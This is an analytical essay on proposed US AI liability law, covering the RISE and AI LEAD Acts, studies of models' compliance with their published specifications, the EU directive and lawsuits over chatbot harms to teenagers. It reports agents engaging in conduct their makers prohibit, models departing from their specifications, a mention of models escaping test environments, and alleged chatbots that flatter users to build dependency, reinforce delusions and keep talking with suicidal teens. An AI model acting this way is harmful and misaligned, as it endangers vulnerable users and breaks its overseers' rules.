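Ahmed and colleagues took 118 statements from rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each one. They kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to draw out both good and bad answers. In the main test, each model answered the prompts for its own developer's rules and then judged its own answers. Even so, Anthropic's model scored only about 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The Google result may mean little for its current products, because the rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Chan points out that it is unclear whether they still apply.

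Some of the low scores reflected badly written rules. Under OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of training, so the AI judges marked down several models for explaining how to do CPR. A reader who took the rule literally would have expected less help in an emergency than the models gave.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses of this kind. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. In one, a user wanted a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would cut IT costs by 50%. They put the requests to 12 models from four companies,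 and the models' responses differed substantially on more than 70,000 of them.

They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, with three AI judges deciding by majority vote. All five complied on 76% of a random sample of the requests, but on only 18% of those where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with each other, although OpenAI had meant them all to follow the same document. All five failed on 5% of the high-disagreement requests, compared with 1% of the random sample.

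Sometimes no answer could have complied with the whole specification. If a user asks for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, the rule to "assume best intentions" favors answering and the safety rules favor refusing.

The judges also disagreed about whether answers complied with the document, with any two of them agreeing on between 68% and 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the resulting outline compliant because it contained no false statements, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions. Lawyers could have the same argument in court over whether a product had departed from its specification.

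Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so their figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. But professionals may need a specification most in those cases, where they can't guess what the model will do.

Autonomous agents may be even less predictable. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) tested 16 models in scenarios involving conduct their makers prohibit. Every model engaged in prohibited conduct, at rates from 2% of runs for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 79% for xAI's Grok 4.3. The prohibitions came from usage policies, which govern what customers may do with a model, so breaking one differs somewhat from departing from a specification. But a lawyer who relied on a usage policy to predict what an agent would refuse to do could be badly wrong.

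Chan wants developers to publish evidence that their models follow their specifications, including test results for each intended behavior and reports of serious violations. He concedes that this could backfire if companies wrote vaguer rules to get better scores. The RISE Act requires performance metrics in the model card but would not require developers to test a model against its own specification. A developer whose product violated its published specification could keep its immunity if it met the bill's other conditions.

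### What the immunity would still buy

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish much of what the bill asks for. OpenAI released its first Model Spec in May 2024. By late 2025 it ran to about 28,000 words, and OpenAI kept a public record of the changes. Anthropic published a constitution of 58 principles in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute complained in 2025 that outsiders could not tell which version Anthropic's current models used, and that Anthropic had not promised to publish updates. Anthropic has since published system prompts for Claude and a new constitution, which *Living constitutions* (2026) identifies as the one used for the current generation of Claude models. To qualify for immunity, the two companies might mainly have to publish their guidance to raters and any remaining hidden text.

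State law now requires other documents. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around safety frameworks, which are developers' plans for assessing and reducing severe risks, and cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. They must also release a report with each new frontier model, which includes some of the same information as a model card.

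The original, tougher version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would also have barred companies from releasing models that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Neither law requires a developer to publish its system prompts, its constitution or its guidance to raters.

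Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the European Commission's AI Office a specification for each model the chapter covers, including the system prompt. The code does not require them to publish these specifications.

The immunity would therefore add little to what people can already read about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, though it would give both companies a reason to keep publishing. It might have more effect on what Google or Meta publish, if they expect enough lawsuits over professional use. In return, some injured patients and clients would lose the right to sue developers, including developers that would have published anyway.

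Congress could instead require the documents without changing liability law. The AI Futures Project had itself recommended that governments consider a mandate, and the think tank IFP has urged Congress to legislate transparency about model specifications. Ball's draft would require developers of language models made primarily for children to publish a specification and an archive of earlier versions. The same duty would apply to any developer with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States whose products minors might foreseeably use. The Federal Trade Commission could seek penalties against developers that didn't comply, and a large developer could not avoid the duty by accepting the risk of lawsuits.

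Ball's plan also involves a trade, but the states would be the ones to give up some authority. For three years, they could not impose new obligations on how developers build and release models in areas such as algorithmic pricing, discrimination and mental health. Injured people could still sue under ordinary state tort law. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball expected that law to serve the country well for at least the next few years.

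## What people harmed by AI could claim under the AI LEAD Act, and from whom

Durbin and Hawley's bill would give people injured by an AI system a federal right to sue its developer and sometimes the business that used it. Ball was content to leave such claims to state tort law. The bill takes most of its rules from several versions of product liability law, and they are not always consistent with one another.

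### What counts as an AI system, a harm and a design

The Senate text of the AI LEAD Act defines an AI system as any software, application, tool or data system that can make or assist with predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods". The system does not have to learn from data. A chatbot qualifies, and read literally, the definition also covers a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. The bill sets no minimum size or cost, and it has no exemption for small companies or for volunteers who give their software away.

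Harm includes death, physical injury and damage to property other than the product itself, as in ordinary product liability law. It also includes financial loss, damage to reputation, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. An investor who lost savings on a chatbot's tip could therefore sue without physical injury, and so could a job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly described as a thief. The grammar leaves unclear whether emotional distress must also meet the "highly offensive" standard.

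The bill's definition of design covers the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. It also covers the usual result of the development process, "including unexpected skills or behaviors". Without these words, developers might argue that a dangerous ability, such as escaping a test environment, was never part of the design, because they do not choose most of what a large model can do. But a behavior that appears once in ten million conversations may not be a "usual result", and anyone suing over a careless design still has to show that the risk was foreseeable.

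### Careless design, missing warnings and broken promises

Under the AI LEAD Act, an injured person can sue a developer on four grounds and has to prove one of them on the balance of probabilities. For example, a user might sue if they asked a chatbot how to clean a bathroom, followed its advice to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, and breathed in gas that damaged their lungs.

To win a claim of careless design, the user must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. They must also prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk at the time of release, and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it. The alternative might be a filter that rival companies already used. An expert could test it by replaying the user's conversation 1,000 times with the filter and 1,000 times without it. If the chatbot recommended the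 mixture 400 times without the filter and 20 times with it, the filter would probably have prevented the injury. If the chatbot still recommended the mixture 300 times with the filter, the developer could argue that three in four such injuries would have happened anyway, and the user could reply that the filtered version gave safe advice 70% of the time.

The user does not need to show an alternative design if the product's design is "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define this phrase. The phrase comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, which gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. An app built to make fake nude pictures of classmates might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot probably would not.

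A court may also infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and other causes were not solely to blame. This could help people who cannot inspect a model. But unlike the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs, the inference rule does not expressly override the alternative-design requirement, so the user might have to propose a fix for a fault that nobody has identified.

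A product that breaks an applicable safety law counts as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. Compliance is evidence in the developer's favor, but it doesn't rule out a finding that the product is defective.

The user could instead claim that the developer should have warned them. They would have to prove that, when the product "left the developer's control", the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge at the time. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers arguably never leaves its control, in which case a court could consider everything the developer had learned up to the day of the injury.

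Developers need not warn about open and obvious risks, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, describes this obviousness defense as unavailable against minors. That is a slight overstatement, since a developer could presumably try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a 17-year-old chemistry student knew the dangers of bleach.

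A developer is also liable if its product does not live up to an express warranty it made and someone is harmed as a result. The user does not have to prove carelessness. Any material promise, statement or description about the product can be a warranty, so an advertisement that a chatbot "never gives dangerous household advice" would give the user a strong case. Eight state attorneys general made a related complaint under state law when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge was that the company had made unfounded claims of safety.

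The warranty rule could discourage the openness that the RISE Act rewards. If a developer states in a published specification that its model refuses certain requests, an injured person could treat that statement as a warranty. Even OpenAI's newer models sometimes depart from the Model Spec, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to publish less or to describe its aims more vaguely.

### Strict liability and the missing cross-reference

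Under the remaining ground, strict liability, a developer is liable if its product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it, even if the developer took all possible care. This phrase comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second), published in 1965. The alternative-design requirement comes almost word for word from the Restatement (Third), which was partly meant to replace the older approach. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015) calls the requirement the most notable and controversial feature of the Restatement (Third). Durbin and Hawley's bill contains both rules and does not settle how they relate.

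The alternative-design requirement applies when someone alleges that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design, as described in subsection (a)(1)". Subsection (a)(1) covers careless design, but "unreasonably dangerous" is the language of strict liability, which is in subsection (a)(4). If a court follows the cross-reference, the requirement does not apply to strict liability. The user with damaged lungs could then describe the chatbot's design as a defective condition, without having to prove carelessness or a safer alternative. Few people would sue for careless design, so the alternative-design requirement would rarely apply.

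The developer would argue that the requirement to show a safer design must apply to every suit over a design, because Congress cannot have meant it to be pointless. On that reading, a user suing under strict liability would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to show a safer design. Strict liability would then often differ little from negligence in practice, because a developer that passed over a reasonable safer design usually looks careless anyway. The bill's text probably favors the user, though. It makes developers strictly liable even if they "exercised all possible care in the design", which suggests that strict liability covers designs.

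Without the alternative-design requirement, courts would need another way to decide which products are defective. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who writes from the defense side, notes that most states divide strict liability by type of defect. The AI LEAD Act has a single category, with no separate claim for manufacturing defects, and she asks what would count as a defect in software.

Under one test, a product is defective if it departs from what its maker intended. The Restatement (Third) uses this test for manufacturing defects. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, explains that it works badly for AI because developers write safety measures as goals, such as filtering out harmful content, so every failure departs from what they intended. Under what Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax", a developer whose filter blocks 990 of every 1,000 dangerous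 answers would be strictly liable for the other ten, while a rival that never tried to filter anything would not be liable under this test for any of the 1,000.

Geistfeld would instead have courts decide whether the product was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning, and argues that this is what section 402A originally meant. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski argue that consumer expectations don't work as a stand-alone test of a design. They were the reporters who drafted the Restatement (Third), so they had reason to defend its approach, but their doubt seems justified for chatbots. Jurors would have to decide how often people expect a chatbot to give dangerous advice, and those expectations change every few months.

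### When the business that used the AI has to pay

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for someone else. The definition covers a bank or a hospital and, read literally, a person using a chatbot at home. Deployers are not liable merely because they own or use a system. A court must also dismiss them from the suit if the developer is a party and can pay, unless they are at fault themselves.

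A deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes harm by intentionally misusing it. Even a blameless deployer may be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer can then seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal costs, though a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little. This rule gives businesses a good reason to buy from developers that can pay damages, but it is harder to justify for home users, who could in theory owe damages because the maker of their AI assistant went bankrupt.

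The US Attorney General would keep a public register of the agents that foreign developers must name, and could ask a court to stop foreign developers without one from deploying their systems. An agent makes it easier to sue a foreign developer but does not help claimants collect damages from one with no American assets, so deployers of foreign models would be at particular risk of being held liable in the developer's place.

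The bill would void terms in a developer's contracts with deployers or users that waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. This is probably aimed at clauses that force people into private arbitration or bar class actions. But the bill never mentions arbitration, and the Supreme Court generally expects Congress to be explicit when it overrides the Federal Arbitration Act.

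### A gym chain changes a licensed model

Suppose a gym chain licenses a general-purpose model, retrains it on its diet plans, and stops it from referring people with medical conditions to a doctor. The resulting AI diet coach tells a diabetic customer to fast for three days. The customer collapses and has $1 million in medical bills and lost earnings.

A substantial modification is a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. If the developer had banned medical uses and tried to block retraining, the chain's changes would probably qualify. The customer could then sue the chain as if it had developed the model. Careless design should be easy to prove, because keeping the behavior the chain removed was an obvious safer alternative.

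If the developer sold retraining as a service and placed few limits on it, the chain's changes do not count as a substantial modification, however reckless the chain was, because the developer should have anticipated such changes. The court then has to dismiss the chain from the federal suit if the developer is a party and can pay, unless the customer can prove intentional misuse. The customer would probably have to sue the chain separately under state negligence law.

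The developer could be liable in both versions. A substantial modification protects the developer only from strict liability, and only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. The customer could still argue that the developer was careless to release a model whose safeguards a gym chain could remove.

Suppose a jury finds the chain 80% responsible and the developer 20%, and the chain has only $300,000. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the customer could collect the missing $700,000 from the developer. The AI LEAD Act also provides for joint and several liability, but only for "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This is close to a contradiction, because the point of joint and several liability is to make one defendant cover another's portion. If a court gave effect to the word "portion", the developer would owe $200,000 and the customer would recover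 only $500,000, half of the loss.

The Future of Life Institute has since written a model bill for state legislatures that handles this more clearly. The bill would authorize joint and several liability across the whole chain of companies behind an AI product (Tsalidis, 2026, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*). It would also void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others, according to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The AI LEAD Act bars only "unreasonable" limits on liability, so it is uncertain whether it would stop the developer from requiring the gym chain to reimburse its $200,000.

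### Who can sue, and for how long

Individuals and attorneys general could seek injunctions, compensation and legal costs. Recovering legal costs matters because in most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers, which can make a small claim too expensive to bring. Only the US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, and the bill does not set their size.

Companies apparently could not sue. The bill's headings and findings refer to harm to businesses, and its definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the clause that creates the right to sue mentions only individuals and government lawyers. This may be a drafting mistake, but as written, the bill would not let the gym chain sue over its own lost business.

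The bill would mainly give state attorneys general the option of suing in federal court. The eight who sued OpenAI in October coordinated their suits and shared lawyers, but each filed in their own state. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts are due to consider many of the same claims in parallel, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Federal courts can assign related cases to one judge for the stages before trial.

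Injured people could sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not start until they turned 18, so someone hurt at 13 could usually sue until 22. The period would also pause during a suit against either a developer or a deployer, which would protect people who sue the wrong company first.

The bill would leave stronger state protections in place, so a developer might win in federal court and still lose under a stricter state rule. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's stated aim of making outcomes more predictable. It also conflicts with President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which, Leake Andersson reports, directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. States have continued to write AI laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence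 Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, contains much the same rules as the federal bill for developers and for deployers that modify or misuse a product.

### Is software a product?

Courts that refused to treat software as a product usually classed it as a service. In 2023 a California court held that social media platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them proceed (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*). In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user, even though the court had refused to extend product liability to them (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*).

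AI companies have had less success arguing that they sell a service rather than a product. In the Character.AI suicide case, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, as opposed to the ideas or expressions in it. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the broader question open, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) saw a growing trend toward treating software as a product, but only in rulings on whether to dismiss a case before either side had gathered full evidence. OpenAI still contests the point. In suits over a 2025 mass shooting, it told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

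Defendants sometimes accept that their software is a product. The Drug and Device Law Blog also describes an Ohio case in which a ride-sharing company tried to defeat a negligence claim over its app by arguing that the state's product liability statute had replaced such claims.

An article in Lawfare argues that courts should stop relying on whether something is tangible, or whether it is a product or a service, and reason from the principles behind product liability. The AI LEAD Act would instead classify every AI system as a product, but that would not settle whether companies can be liable for what a chatbot says. The bill's findings describe it as not "implicating expressive speech", but the sections that create liability have no exception for ideas or opinions, so developers would still invoke the First Amendment. Barnes & Thornburg expects product status to rule out arguments based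 on Section 230 as well, but the bill never mentions Section 230, so a court would have to decide.

### Objections to the bill's breadth and its reach into the past

Lanphear doubts that anyone knows what a distortion of behavior is or how to prove one. She also objects to inferring a defect from the kind of accident that "ordinarily" results from one, because a model's output depends on its training, its safeguards and the user's prompt. And she calls it biased to treat a breach of a safety rule as conclusive but compliance as only evidence. The last two objections are weaker, since both rules appear almost word for word in the Restatement (Third). Her doubt about distorted behavior is fairer. Privacy law has long used the test "highly offensive to a reasonable person", but advertising and recommendation systems exist to change behavior, and the bill gives no guidance on when they go too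 far.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that other opponents fear unclear liability could deter startups. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which supports the bill, argues that the law should require reasonable care without prescribing how to take it, because the best ways to make AI safe will change.

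This is a good argument for a general duty, but not for such a wide definition of AI. Congress could impose the same duty on far fewer products. The Future of Life Institute's model bill covers only the few companies that train or control frontier models, and leaves out ordinary software developers, university researchers and startups.

The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg warns that this raises fairness and due process concerns. Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary restates the rule without defending it. The Supreme Court has allowed some retroactive laws, but not all. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), it upheld a statute that made coal companies pay for lung disease in miners who had already left the industry. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it struck down one that charged a company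 for miners' health care decades after the company had stopped mining coal.

AI developers might struggle to show that their burden resembles the one in the second case, because most of the injuries are recent and the four-year limit would bar claims over many older ones. The policy argument against the rule is stronger, because retroactive liability cannot make a developer take more care over a product it has already released, though it would compensate families who have already lost someone.

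### Where the wording came from

Leake Andersson points out that the AI LEAD Act draws partly on the *Product Liability Act*, a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. The bill reuses ALEC's definitions of a claimant, a design and an express warranty with small changes. ALEC's model also lets an injured person sue a seller when the manufacturer is out of reach or cannot pay, and the bill would similarly let people sue deployers in place of developers.

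Durbin and Hawley left out many of the protections for manufacturers in ALEC's model act. Under that act, nobody can recover for emotional harm without a physical injury, and commercial losses are not covered. A chatbot user would have to show that they relied on a warranty about safety, and that a safer design would not have made the chatbot significantly less useful. The model act also replaces other theories of liability, whereas the AI LEAD Act adds to them.

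The bill's definitions of developer and deployer closely match those in the Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. The Center, a nonprofit that criticizes the design of social media and AI products, later welcomed the bill. The drafters may have worked directly from the framework or from a state bill. *Legislators have filed AI 'duty of care' liability bills in 10 states* (2025) counted 11 AI liability bills by March of that year.

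Here too, the senators dropped limits on liability. The framework covers only "inherently dangerous" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, medical devices and critical infrastructure. It does not count small businesses as deployers. It also requires developers to deal with dangers they should have discovered after release, a duty the AI LEAD Act does not state.

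The AI LEAD Act's most interesting omission is the framework's reward for publishing. Under the framework, a developer that tested its system to federal standards, reduced and disclosed the risks, and published an "AI Data Sheet" would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. An injured person could still win by proving otherwise. This is a milder version of the RISE Act's trade, and arguably a better one, because it gives developers a reason to publish without blocking lawsuits by people they have carelessly injured.

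### The EU's revised directive

The European Union has already adopted similar rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, as Inside Privacy explains. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so claimants do not have to propose a better design.

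Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new EU rules that give claimants access to evidence and let courts presume a defect or its link to the damage, unless the company rebuts the presumption. American claimants can already demand a company's documents before trial. The AI LEAD Act is tougher on companies that break safety rules because, as Lanphear notes, a breach would establish the defect, while under the directive it only creates a presumption.

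The directive compensates only natural persons, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. They can recover for psychological harm as well as physical injury and property damage, but not for purely financial losses or a damaged reputation. The gym customer could probably sue under either the directive or the American bill, but the investor with the bad tip would have a case only under the bill.

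The AI LEAD Act and the EU directive also differ in which products they cover by date and how much local law can vary. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that member states may not depart from the directive's common rules, and that older products stay under the previous regime unless a substantial update brings them under the new one. European companies therefore had two years' notice and one main set of rules, neither of which the AI LEAD Act would give American developers.

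### The two bills side by side

The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act would conflict in hospitals. Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill* notes that the AI LEAD Act covers AI in health care settings. The patient with the missed tumor could use it to sue the developer for training its scan reader carelessly, but the RISE Act would block that kind of suit. If Congress passed both without reconciling them, a court might well let the RISE Act's narrow immunity prevail over the AI LEAD Act's general liability.

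| | AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | RISE Act (S. 2081) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on lawsuits | Creates a federal right to sue | Blocks some suits that state law allows |
| AI covered | Almost any software that helps make decisions | AI that licensed professionals use to serve clients |
| What developers must publish | Nothing, though they may owe users warnings | A model card and specification, if they want immunity |
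| Effect of meeting safety or disclosure rules | Evidence in the developer's favor | Immunity, except for recklessness or willful misconduct |
| Who may have to pay | The developer, or a deployer that modifies, misuses or stands in | The professional if careless, and any developer without immunity |
| State law | Survives unless it conflicts, and can be stronger | Gives way where the immunity applies |

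## Whether lawsuits change how AI products are designed

The AI LEAD Act would make AI safer only if the threat of lawsuits led companies to change their products. The tech-justice and child-safety groups that endorsed the bill expect companies to make these changes before release. The lawsuits that families have brought over chatbots since 2024 are the best available evidence on whether these groups are right.

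### Damages and documents

Suppose a chatbot company could spend $30 million on a system that recognizes users in crisis and steers them to help. Without it, the company expects 20 families to have claims worth $5 million each. If all 20 sued and won, the company would owe $100 million, so it would build the system. If only four did, it would owe $20 million, and it would save money by paying them instead. The AI LEAD Act would declare AI systems to be products, which would probably raise the share of families who win and could change the company's decision even if awards got no larger.

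Lawsuits can also expose a company's internal records, because each side can demand the other's emails, test results and meeting notes before trial. If these show that managers rejected a cheap fix proposed by engineers, a jury may add punitive damages, and customers may read about it in the news. A company that foresees this has a reason to act on its engineers' warnings, but also to discourage engineers from writing them down.

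The textbook example is the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, jurors learned that Ford's crash tests had exposed the weakness and that about $15 of improvements per car would have made the tank much safer. In 1978 they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford recalled the Pinto a few months later. But a magazine had published an exposé in 1977, and federal regulators had made an initial finding of a defect in May 1978, so even here the lawsuit's effect is hard to judge.

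### What the endorsers argue

The Tech Justice Law Project, now called Tech Justice Law, represents people who say technology companies have harmed them. Its founder, Meetali Jain, argued that strong product liability law makes companies think about safety throughout development, not only after a product fails. The Center for Humane Technology likewise expects developers to design responsibly from the outset, and adds that consumers currently have no clear path to accountability. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that shares some of the project's cases, wants product liability to force companies to put consumer safety at the forefront of their economic analysis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

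Other endorsers argued that AI deserves no special treatment. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the Transparency Coalition pointed to more than 120 years of product liability and consumer protection law, covering products from car brakes to aspirin. Fairplay, a child-safety group, praised the bill for letting law enforcers as well as families sue companies. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *NCOSE Supports A.I. LEAD Act to Confront AI Harms* (2025) named cars, consumer electronics and medical devices as industries that thrive under product liability.

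These comparisons are good evidence that an industry can survive product liability, but weaker evidence that lawsuits make products safe, because federal agencies also regulate carmakers and device makers.

Some of the endorsers would gain from more litigation. The Social Media Victims Law Center makes its money from such suits, and the American Association for Justice, which also backed the bill, is the main lobby for trial lawyers. Bria AI was the only AI developer on the committee's list. Its strategy chief, Vered Horesh, said the bill's greatest value was in setting clear standards for responsible development, which is an odd reason to support it because the bill prescribes no development steps.

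### The hearing and the first cases

Durbin previewed the bill in September 2025 at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing, where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children. Two of them, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, had lost teenage sons to suicide. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented families who testified, said the parents described products that misleadingly imitated humans and had no basic means of intervening in a mental health crisis. Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill about two weeks later.

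Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI's lawyers compared her suit to failed ones over music, films and video games, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). They argued that the First Amendment barred the suit and that product liability law does not apply to a service or to ideas. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, so the company could raise its First Amendment argument again with more evidence.

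No court answered the question in Garcia's case. Character.AI, its two founders and Google settled it and four other cases in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or ask to reopen the case. Settling was probably the best result for the families, but it meant no jury saw Character.AI's internal records and other developers learned little about what they would have to pay for.

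The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI had technology to cut off users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it when conversations turned to self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If that is true, the Raines could easily propose a safer design, since OpenAI had already built most of it. Published specifications can also help people sue. The Raines later amended their complaint to argue that OpenAI had loosened its written rules for conversations about suicide, and they relied partly on successive versions of the company's Model Spec.

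OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's position that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. His earlier history could help OpenAI on causation. The referrals may also help its defense, but they suggest that the chatbot could detect the danger and still kept the conversation going.

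In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen. The families' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). In these cases too, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. If the court agrees, the families will have only their negligence claims.

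OpenAI also has to defend some suits elsewhere. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a case brought by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The judge doubted that a related state case over the mother's death would resolve every issue in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

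Courts can sometimes step in before an injury gets worse. In another April case, a woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for several weeks while the court considered a longer ban (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order applied only to his account and did not change ChatGPT's design.

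### What the companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI both restricted what teenagers could do with their chatbots while these suits were going on.

| When | What the company did | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced content limits for minors and a reminder after an hour of chatting | Garcia had just sued |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls | Two Texas families had just sued |
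| September 2025 | OpenAI launched parental controls and said it would estimate users' ages | The Raines had sued in August, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry, and the Senate held its hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters | California had enacted a companion chatbot law, and senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors |

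OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, including better content blocking and easier access to emergency services. The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but newspapers also covered Adam's death that day, and OpenAI might have responded to the coverage alone. The family could have made Adam's conversations public without going to court, because his father had found them on Adam's phone.

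Meta is a rough comparison. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Hawley opened an investigation, and about two weeks after the story, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. Meta had not yet faced a suit like Garcia's, but it was already defending thousands of suits over social media, so its lawyers had good reason to worry about how a jury might view the guidelines.

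Character.AI said it closed open-ended chats to minors because of news reports and questions from regulators. But the company was facing several lawsuits and would hardly have wanted to credit them, so its explanation isn't strong evidence that the lawsuits were unimportant.

State law is a less likely cause of the earlier changes. California's statute requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks. It took effect in January 2026, after everything in the table, although the companies could anticipate it for most of 2025. It also lets injured people sue, which makes it partly a liability law.

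The lawsuits probably made these changes happen sooner, though reporters and legislators might have forced many of them eventually. This is a weaker effect than the AI LEAD Act's endorsers hope for. They argue that the bill would lead companies to make changes before release, whereas Character.AI and OpenAI made theirs after children had died and their families had sued.

The changes are also mostly controls around the model, while many of the complaints are about how the model talks. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 say that some of its models flatter users and imitate human emotion to build dependency, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions over several months, and did not end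 the conversation or alert emergency services when he talked about suicide. OpenAI may dispute this, but if the family is right, the new controls did not fix the problem.

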